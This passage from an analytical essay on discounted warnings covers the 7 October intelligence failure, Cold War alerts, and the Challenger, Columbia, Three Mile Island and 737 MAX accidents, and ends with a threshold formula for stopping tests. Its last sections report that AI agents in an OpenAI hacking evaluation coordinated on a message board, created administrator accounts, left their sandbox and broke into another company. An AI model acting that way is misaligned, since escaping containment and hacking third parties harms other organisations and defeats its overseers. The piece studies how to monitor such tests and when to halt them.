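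| November 2022 | A Southern Command document of about 60 pages gives one page to a large attack above ground, and calls it a "raid" |
| July 2023 | An analyst warns that Hamas is rehearsing the plan |
| September 2023 | The review unit's head warns of a confrontation |

The analyst, known publicly as V., was a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's communications-interception unit. On 6 July 2023 she warned that a Hamas exercise matched the attack plan and that Hamas was more capable than the army believed. The Week's *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7* recounts that a colonel in the Gaza Division replied that the scenario was "totally imaginative" and that Israel should "wait patiently". The Washington Times (2023) quotes the answer to this view: "It is a plan designed to start a war."

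Before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, soldiers watching the border saw Hamas fighters placing explosives and practising blowing up a mock fence, according to The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*. Lawfare describes an intelligence report that predicted Hamas would take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 it took.

Most senior officers believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. They saw Jericho Wall as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, not something it was about to do. They had evidence for this view. The plan had no date, and Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Even the plan's author, Raad Saad, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. Hamas also worked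 to seem peaceful. The army's inquiry, quoted in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), found that Hamas used deception "systematically".

Southern Command's worst case for a surprise attack was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Jericho Wall, the Hamas attack plan, looked absurd by comparison. But the planners who wrote the worst case already thought Hamas was weak, so an officer who rejected the plan for exceeding it was relying on that same belief, not on independent evidence.

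Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018. They thought it was a recent idea, but Hamas had been working on it for at least five years. Bergman and Goldman report that the document circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, but Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, has said he first heard of it in late October 2023. Both accounts may be true if the document circulated only below his level.

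Late on 6 October, large numbers of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes how an intelligence officer checked this against a list of raid indicators that the army had developed with the security service Shin Bet. The SIM cards were not the key indicator on the list, and Hamas had reportedly activated such cards during earlier exercises. Commanders conferred through the night. According to press accounts, they raised air and naval readiness but not ground readiness, partly because they feared Hamas would notice and react.

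The army then investigated itself more than once. A panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, spent five months reviewing 25 of the internal inquiries, according to Ynet. It listed six causes, including a false picture of Hamas, a lack of engagement with Jericho Wall and poor decisions on the last night. The panel concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, Israel National News reports. Israel National News's *This is how the intelligence failure happened* quotes another retired general, Roni Numa, as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." He also criticised units that had hoped to replace Arabic experts with speech-to-text software. On 4 October 2026, the army closed its inquiries into the attack, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). The army also gave V. a certificate of appreciation.

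These inquiries are less independent than the Agranat Commission was, and Numa's mandate excludes political leaders. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that the commander of Unit 8200 told fellow officers the army's investigation had overlooked key questions about root causes.

Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military* that the Israeli army now plans to prepare for surprise based on what an enemy can do rather than what the enemy intends. This would have helped in 1973, when the Egyptian forces were in plain view, but less in 2023, because the army had also misjudged Hamas's capabilities. The army's plan to update its worst-case scenarios every six months addresses that problem more directly.

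### Why the review unit did not prevent it

The Agranat Commission found that only one body in Israel assessed intelligence, so that body's conclusions reached the cabinet unopposed. The army responded by setting up a review unit, Ipcha Mistabra, also called the Devil's Advocate Unit. By 2023 the unit had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures*.

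The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head circulated dissenting papers on 21 and 26 September 2023 and made the same case at two meetings. This account comes from a letter he wrote that December, when he had a strong motive to show that he had been right, but the papers are dated, so others can check them. In the passages made public, he argued that Hamas would act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. Those passages do not mention Jericho Wall or the exercises.

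V. had evidence of what Hamas was preparing but could not get it past a colonel. The head of the review unit could reach the country's leaders, but he mainly had an argument about motive. The evidence and the argument would have made a much stronger case together, but the published accounts give no indication that anyone combined them.

Dissent from an official dissenter is also weak evidence. Suppose the unit objects in 90 per cent of cases where the prevailing view is wrong and in 60 per cent of cases where it is right. Its objection then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so a general who hears it would be right not to change much. An objection from someone who usually agrees would be stronger evidence. The unit could have made its objections more informative by objecting less often, or by attaching a probability to each.

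The army also created temporary "red teams" that September to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of the month, they largely agreed that Hamas's leader was acting pragmatically. The red teams presumably used the same intelligence as everyone else, some of which Hamas had shaped. Looking for new evidence, such as whether Hamas commanders had adopted the plan, would have been more useful than asking more people to reinterpret the same intelligence.

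The unit also could not move any troops. A reviewer who can only write papers has to persuade the people whose judgement he is criticising. If the army had agreed beforehand to send extra companies to the border when Hamas rehearsed the captured plan, V. would not have needed to win an argument about what Hamas wanted.

### When disbelief was right

By contrast, Soviet leaders in the early 1980s thought the United States might be planning a nuclear first strike. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began an operation known as RYAN to watch for signs of one. Officers abroad had to report signs such as lights on late in government offices and changes in blood donation. Most of these signs are about as common in peacetime as before a war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues doubted the plan existed but reported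 the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Soviet leaders could then take the reports they had requested as confirmation of a planned attack.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. An exercise can also disguise preparations for an attack, as Egypt's had ten years earlier. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

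Historians still disagree about how dangerous the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 was. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real risk of imminent war. A 1990 review for the US president, declassified in 2015, found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from former Soviet allies to argue that their intelligence services knew it was only an exercise.

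Good evidence supports the aircraft alert, but commanders who thought an attack very unlikely could have ordered it as a precaution. Much of the evidence for real fear comes from Gordievsky, who was in London and could not see what the leaders in Moscow believed. The evidence that those leaders came close to launching anything is weak, though many of the records that could settle the question are still closed.

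Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. A matching alert might have looked like the attack that RYAN was meant to detect. The 1990 review described his decision as fortunate, but noted that he had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

Six weeks before the exercise, on 26 September, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was new. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alerts.

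Petrov rejected a warning because it did not fit his idea of how an enemy would attack, much as Zeira had in 1973. His reasons were better in some respects. He had grounds to doubt the warning system itself, and radar would show within minutes if he was wrong. A false report from him could have contributed to a nuclear war, whereas a needless call-up of Israeli reserves would have cost money and disrupted lives. But Petrov later said he had not been sure, and put the odds that the alert was real at about even. His superiors might have doubted the alert even if he had passed it on as real, so nobody can say how close the world came to war that night.

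### Ukraine in 2022

From late 2021 the United States warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and it published an unusual amount of its intelligence. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russia did so six days later.

Many allies had doubted the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. Ukraine's president complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French analysts had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost and thought Russia had other options.

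People who doubted the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 had reasonable evidence. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then withdrawn some of them. The force looked too small to occupy such a large country. American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 had also been wrong, but many of the warnings about Ukraine could be checked against commercial satellite images, which showed the troops.

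The French were right that invading Ukraine would be costly, but they wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too. American officials correctly predicted the invasion, but many expected Kyiv to fall within days. Like the French, people who doubted that Japan would attack in 1941, Egypt in 1973 or Hamas in 2023 started from a fairly accurate view of how badly the attacker might fare. The scholar Michael Handel thought a very risky attack could become less risky because the defender assumes no one would try it. An analyst can guard against this by estimating separately whether an attack would succeed and whether the attacker believes it would.

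### What such cases can prove

Everyone who studies these cases knows how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgment. He gave people a description of a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while people who had read that the British won put it at about 57 per cent. Other groups read that a different outcome had occurred, and they also tended to rate the outcome they had read about as more likely. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their estimates.

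His participants also changed their minds about which facts in the description mattered. Investigators can do the same when they sort signals from noise. The colonel who dismissed V. was wrong, but a reader who knows about 7 October will find her email more compelling than any reader could have in July 2023. Wohlstetter (1965) remarked in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* that the mood before the Cuban missile crisis was already hard to recall less than three years later. Probabilities written down at the time are the best protection, because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

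Hindsight can also make people's judgment look better than it was. If the satellite warning had been correct, historians might describe Petrov as another officer who trusted his assumptions over the evidence.

Choosing only failures causes a separate problem. The cases fall into four groups, and books about surprise attacks draw mostly on one of them.

| | People in charge believed it | People in charge doubted it |
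|---|---|---|
| **The warning was true** | Midway, 1942; Ukraine, 2022 (Washington) | Pearl Harbor; the Soviet Union, 1941; Israel, 1973 and 2023; Ukraine, 2022 (Paris) |
| **The warning was false** | Curveball's claims about Iraq | Petrov's alert |

In a hypothetical period of 1,000 months, 20 months end in a surprise attack. Junior officers give a warning in 18 of those 20 months and in 294 of the other 980, so only 18 of the 312 months with a warning, about 6 per cent, end in an attack. Someone who studies only the attacks will find that juniors warned of 90 per cent of them and conclude that generals should listen. That advice may be sound, but the generals' record of ignoring juniors would look much better over the whole period than in books that cover only the attacks.

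AI developers could avoid this mistake more easily than intelligence services can, because they keep records of runs in which nothing went wrong.

Successful warnings can also be hard to count. If a defender believes a warning and reinforces the border, the attacker may call off the attack, making the warning look like a false alarm. Some reports suggest that Hamas postponed an attack planned for a Jewish holiday in spring 2023 after noticing changes in Israeli deployments. Ynet reports that Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice before October 2023 and that Israeli intelligence did not realise this at the time.

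The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought policymakers, rather than collectors or analysts, usually make the fatal mistakes, often by not believing what they are told. Evidence is ambiguous, leaders are short of time, and each reform creates new problems. More sensitive warning systems produce more false alarms, which lead people to ignore them. A devil's advocate is usually wrong, so people come to listen to him only as a formality. Israel's experience in September 2023 fits Betts's argument well.

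Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compared intelligence failures, including Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, with attacks that intelligence helped prevent or defeat. He concluded that prevention needs precise warning of a particular attack and leaders who are receptive to it. General warnings are easy to get but give people little to act on.

The Battle of Midway was an American intelligence success. In May 1942, American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese target "AF" was Midway, a small island base in the Pacific. They had the base announce by radio that it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Nimitz, who trusted his codebreakers, sent his aircraft carriers to wait nearby. The test was a much better use of effort than arguing further over the existing messages.

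Midway is an imperfect comparison with Pearl Harbor, though, because the two countries were at war by the time of Midway and no American admiral needed convincing that Japan might attack. Prevented attacks also have their own selection problem, since governments publicise some and keep others secret, and some of the plots would have failed anyway.

Dahl's conditions only partly explain the Israeli failure of 2023. IDA, an American research institute, concluded that Israel had both strategic and tactical warning. The plan was remarkably precise about how Hamas would attack, but it lacked a date, and Israel's leaders were not receptive. Precise warnings can also be false. Petrov's satellites indicated an exact number of missiles, and Curveball described mobile weapons plants in detail, but neither the missiles nor the plants existed.

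Betts and Dahl disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Betts can be right that some warnings will always fail even if Dahl is right that better evidence and more receptive leaders would make failures rarer. Neither can say how much rarer without knowing how many true and false warnings governments received, and no public record comes close to listing them all.

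## Engineering warnings that were received and discounted

Official inquiries into four American engineering accidents found that some warnings reached nobody who felt responsible for answering them. In other cases, people heard a warning, understood it and carried on. Deception can't explain why people discount warnings in engineering accidents, because no enemy is trying to hide the danger.

### Three Mile Island

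On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve should have closed once the pressure in the cooling system dropped. Water escaped through it, but the level rose in the tank that operators used to judge how full the system was. They wrongly concluded that there was plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm.

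The same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, but the valve stayed open for over two hours. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, and much of the core was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone.

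Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed both reactors, had warned of this 13 months earlier. He wrote in an internal memo that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Dunn wanted the company to give operators clearer instructions. Colleagues worried that following his advice could overfill the system, and the manager they consulted treated the matter as routine. The company sent no new instructions before the accident. Nuclear regulators adopted precursor scoring, which uses reasoning much like Dunn's, only after Three Mile Island.

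An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also pointed out the problem in January 1978. That April, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent a similar analysis to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company had not told its customers. A stuck valve would have looked like a rare fault to operators at any one plant, and only the manufacturer was well placed to see the pattern.

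Nobody seems to have shown that Dunn was wrong. His warning failed because no one had to act on it or explain why they hadn't.

The plant's staff had also got used to high temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve, which can mean that the valve is stuck open. Their procedures required them to close the backup valve if the pipe went above 130°F. It had been well above that for weeks, and they had left the backup valve open. If the pipe is hot every day, another hot reading has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

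### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and rubber stiffens in the cold, which makes it slower to fill a gap.

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. In a teleconference with NASA, they recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. More soot had leaked past an O-ring on that flight than on any other. Someone objected that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F.

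The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the discussion from testimony. It found that the managers had compared only the flights on which O-rings were damaged. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are added:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
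|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. The managers could have seen this because they already had the records of the undamaged flights.

Damage to a ring is much less serious than the loss of a shuttle. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the flight records to estimate the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure. They estimated at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, and about 2 per cent at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because no shuttle had flown at a temperature near that.

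A 13 per cent risk would have been a strong reason to wait for a warmer day. But it also means that Challenger would probably have survived the launch, so even this analysis could not have proved that the O-rings would fail. Thiokol's people came to believe that NASA wanted such proof. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by their recommendation against launching. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. He later testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", when normally Thiokol had to prove that it was.

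NASA's managers remembered the evening differently. Hardy said the discussion was much like those before earlier flights, and that he would not have launched over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, said that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was in effect proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. His point about procedure was fair, but the lack of a rule meant only that nobody had decided what to do in the cold.

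Earlier the same day, NASA had called off a launch because of strong crosswinds, apparently with little argument, so it was willing to delay. But wind was a familiar reason to delay, while the engineers had only a few hours to build a case for a new one.

NASA's reluctance to use statistics probably made this harder. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued hardest for a delay, was asked that evening to quantify his concerns and said he couldn't. A table of all the flights would have been a first step toward quantifying them.

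### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit and at least eight missed opportunities that might have revealed the damage. NASA never got the pictures. The foam had made a hole in the wing. On 1 February 2003, hot gas entered through the hole as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

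According to Aerospace America, one request ended when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, could not find out who had made it and told the Defense Department's liaison, "I don't think we need to pursue this." Steven Wallace, a member of the board, thought that she and other managers had suppressed open communication. Ham answered that everyone had been trying to do the right thing with the best information they had.

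To justify asking for pictures, the engineers had to show that the damage might be serious, but they needed the pictures to show that. The board found that they had to prove the situation was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had felt they did before the Challenger launch in 1986. This demand was harder to defend than the one in 1986 because nobody was proposing to cancel anything. Taking a picture would have used some staff time and perhaps some of the crew's, and could have shown whether the shuttle was in danger.

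The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress during the investigation that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle might have been possible, though difficult and risky. The managers were wrong not to get pictures, whether or not a rescue would have worked, because they didn't know how bad the damage was or what they could do about it.

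The foam strike seemed less urgent because such strikes had become familiar. NASA's design required that the tank not shed debris, but debris damaged over 300 of Columbia's heat-resistant tiles on its first flight in 1981, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) notes that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam had broken away from the same part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. When it happened again in October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, managers declined to classify it as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again.

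### The 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, took the warning about Boeing's 737 MAX seriously enough to calculate how many people might die. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

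In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing never corrected the software. The FAA used the analysis to support requiring a permanent fix, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on it. Until then, it relied on an emergency directive from November, which reminded pilots how to respond if the nose kept going down but did not mention MCAS by name. In its analysis, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

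A congressional committee revealed the estimate at a hearing a year later. It afterwards wrote that the FAA and Boeing had "gambled with the public's safety", in a report quoted by Good Morning America. But the estimate covered decades of flying by thousands of planes, most of which Boeing had not yet built. Suppose that the fleet would grow to 4,800 planes, that each would fly for 30 years, and that about 300 were in service between the two crashes. Then the chance of another crash in those 19 weeks was

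15 × (300 ÷ 4,800) × (19 weeks ÷ 30 years) ≈ 0.011, or about 1 per cent.

Regulators often let a plane with a known flaw fly for a limited time while the manufacturer fixes it, and they would otherwise have to ground a great many planes. But even a 1 per cent chance of killing well over 100 people is a large risk to accept for a few months' flying. The true risk was probably much higher, because a second crash within 19 weeks would be very unlikely if the estimate was right, but not if the risk was, say, 50 times greater.

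The assumption about pilots was the obvious one to question. A crew had just failed to regain control, and years earlier a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discusses that test. If one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of crashes would rise from 15 to about 150.

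The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). That is a reason for some caution about words like "gambled", but not about the estimate, which was the FAA's own.

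### Disasters that build up unnoticed

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on accidents and disasters for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that a disaster usually begins years before anything explodes or crashes. People start with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and rules based on those beliefs. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that don't fit the beliefs pile up, and people fail to notice or misunderstand them. Finally something happens that they can't ignore, and after the rescue they revise their beliefs and rules.

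Turner gave several reasons why the events go unnoticed. Different people hold different pieces of the information. People dismiss complaints from outsiders, let rules go out of date, and are reluctant to fear the worst. They may also be busy with a more familiar problem, which he called a decoy.

Three Mile Island fits this account well. People at a manufacturer, a regulator and a power company understood the danger, but the operators who needed the information did not have it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's focus on large pipe breaks was a decoy that drew attention away from small leaks. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that a major 1974 study had found small leaks much more likely. By that study's figures, an accident like this one should have been expected in the about 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

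Turner's theory is less helpful for forecasting, because every large organisation has odd events that nobody has connected, and most never lead to anything. People can recognise an incubation period with confidence only after the disaster that ends it. The theory does suggest looking wherever several groups each know part of something and no one has the job of putting the parts together.

### When the anomaly becomes the standard

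Turner's account doesn't fit Challenger as well, because people had noticed the O-ring damage and discussed it for years. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, offers a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something the design did not allow for, analyse it, conclude that the risk is acceptable, and fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, they treat that amount of damage as normal and compare the next anomaly with it instead of with the original design.

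The records collected by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident show that NASA repeatedly discounted evidence of O-ring damage. The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. In November 1981 hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of one ring. By March 1984 NASA was accepting the possibility of 0.090 inches, because a ring had still sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing. That left a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, although the latest model had put the maximum at 0.070. NASA then imposed a constraint that should have stopped launches until the problem was under control, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row.

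That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although its engineers were still working on a solution. Asked why, one engineer told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy testified that this entry was a mistake.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which "we got away with it last time" becomes a reason to worry less. A safe flight is some evidence of safety, but not much. If each flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. If the risk was only 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 98 per cent, which is only about 2.6 times as high. Seven of those 24 flights also came back with damage that the designers had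 not expected.

Vaughan thought that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the rules let them accept a little more risk each time. She did not think they had knowingly broken rules or gambled with lives. The warnings also arrived one by one, mixed with reassuring results, so they looked weaker at the time than they did to investigators afterwards. The Columbia board adopted her idea and used it to compare the two shuttle accidents.

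Her critics have raised three main objections. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that she put too much weight on culture and too little on power. NASA was Thiokol's customer, and Boisjoly believed his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. But Thiokol's most senior manager in the discussion testified that NASA's remarks had not made much difference to him, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

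A second objection is that many of the engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. Robert Ebeling of Thiokol began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem. Vaughan answered that the engineers lost on the final night because NASA's technical culture required numbers and they had too few. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation from normalisation. Normalisation accounts well for the flights from 1981 to 1985, but pressure and the reversed burden of proof probably explain more of what happened on the final night.

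The third objection concerns hindsight. Every complex organisation comes to accept some departures from its original design, and many turn out to be harmless. Vaughan's in-depth study of one disaster can show how normalisation works but not how often it leads to disaster.

### A checklist for decisions in progress

A monitor can't use these accounts directly, because people don't report that they are normalising deviance. But when people discount warnings, they leave traces in meetings, emails and tracking systems. Each sign below appeared in at least one of the four cases, though the same behaviour can also be legitimate.

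| Sign | Where it appeared | When it may be legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Those who want to stop must prove that there is danger | Challenger, Columbia | Stopping is itself dangerous |
| Someone reclassifies an anomaly as routine | O-ring damage, foam strikes | A test has explained it, and the new limit correctly predicts later results |
| Someone cites survival as evidence of safety | Challenger | There have been many trials, with no unexplained damage |
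| Someone closes a problem before fixing it | Challenger | Never, if closing it ends the reviews |
| The warning shrinks on its way up | Challenger | The summary keeps the main reason for concern |
| A calculation makes a known risk look tolerable | 737 MAX | Someone has tested the assumption that matters most |

The fifth sign comes from a review in February 1985. In an 18-page analysis, Thiokol said that low temperature had made leaks more likely. The version that reached NASA headquarters was one page long and did not mention temperature.

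The main problem with Dunn's memo, which this list doesn't cover, was that colleagues raised an objection and nobody settled it. A monitor also needs to look for unanswered warnings, which are easy to find if every warning has a named person who must reply by a certain date.

No one appears to have tested a list like this on decisions that turned out well, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. NASA must have reclassified many anomalies that really were harmless. If one sign appears, it is reasonable to ask a question such as "What result would make us stop?", and if several appear together, to bring in someone who has no stake in the schedule.

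The AI record clearly shows one of the six signs. News of the agents' message board, discovered in June, was weakened or lost on its way to OpenAI's leaders. The warning may also have been reclassified as acceptable, since the on-call staff advised that the test could continue and some researchers had seen such boards before. But the staff's reasons are not public, and the researchers may have seen the earlier boards without deciding that they were acceptable.

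On present evidence, Turner's account of scattered information explains the weeks before the July attack better than Vaughan's account of shifting standards. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI had to prove danger before stopping a test, or argued that earlier escapes had done no harm. Before restarting the evaluations on 7 July, OpenAI repaired the server flaw it knew about. That flaw looks more like one of Turner's decoys, a familiar security problem that drew attention away from what the agents were doing together.

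More evidence could change that. The Challenger commission questioned the engineers and managers in detail, and much of what we know about the burden of proof that night comes from their answers. OpenAI's responders have given no comparable public testimony. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a severe alert within half an hour, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

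## Deciding when to raise the alarm

How much evidence people should need before they stop a test depends on how bad each mistake would be. Stopping a harmless test wastes some time, while letting a dangerous one continue can hurt other people. If the second mistake is much worse, it makes sense to stop many tests that are probably harmless.

### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and *C* the cost of an unneeded stop. Let *L* be the net loss that a timely stop avoids, meaning the harm it prevents minus the cost of the stop itself. Stopping gains *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when

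*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 200, the threshold is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5 per cent. A monitor who uses this threshold has to accept that most stops will be needless. At the threshold, 200 of every 201 stops would be needless, and the loss avoided by the one useful stop would equal the combined losses from the others. People who ask whether an incident is "more likely than not" are using a threshold of 50 per cent, which is right only if a needless stop and a missed incident are equally harmful.

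### The alert of 27 June

The figures here are invented, because OpenAI has not published figures for the harm either mistake would have done when its on-call staff advised against stopping the hacking test. Its account does give a rough guide to *C*. When the package server failed in early July, OpenAI's cyber evaluations resumed after about two days, so let the loss from a two-day stop be 1.

*L* is harder to estimate. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company rebuilt a server cluster after the July attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Hugging Face also had to make repairs. Suppose that a break-in like this costs as much as 2,000 two-day stops, that agents outside their sandbox go on to break into another company one time in five, and that a stop prevents half of those break-ins. A stop then avoids an average loss equal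 to 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 200 stops. Subtracting the cost of the stop itself hardly changes this figure, so the threshold is about 0.5 per cent.

The probability that agents were acting outside their sandbox was about 9 per cent, assuming a prior of 0.1 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 100 for the message board. This probability is arguably too low, since the responders had already worked out that agents were using the server to get into the rest of the network. The table gives the probability under different assumptions, mostly changed one at a time.

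| What changes | Probability | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 0.5% | Stop |
| A stop costs ten times as much | 9% | 5% | Stop |
| A break-in costs a tenth as much | 9% | 5% | Stop |
| A stop prevents 1 break-in in 20, not half | 9% | 5% | Stop |
| The message board has a ratio of 10 | 1% | 0.5% | Stop |
| The message board has a ratio of 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | Carry on |
| The board has a ratio of 10 and a stop prevents 1 break-in in 20 | 1% | 5% | Carry on |

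The formula is easier to check in odds. Stopping is right when

prior odds × likelihood ratio × (*L* ÷ *C*) > 1

In the first row, the left-hand side is about 20, so carrying on becomes the better choice only if the assumptions together overstate the case for stopping by a factor of more than 20. A tenfold error in any one of the estimated losses would not be enough to change the decision, but treating the message board as normal for a hacking test would. How the board is interpreted therefore matters more than any of the estimated losses.

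The weakest of the other assumptions is that a stop would have helped. The July outage was in effect a two-day stop, and it didn't keep agents off the internet for long. But with the other figures unchanged, a stop on 27 June would have been worthwhile even with only about a 3 per cent chance of preventing a break-in. The real chance was probably higher, because agents had created two administrator accounts on the server the evening before, and a proper search would probably have found them while the responders were still thinking about the message board. On these assumptions, the responders should have stopped the test, although a stop might not have prevented the attack.

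### Hits, misses and false alarms

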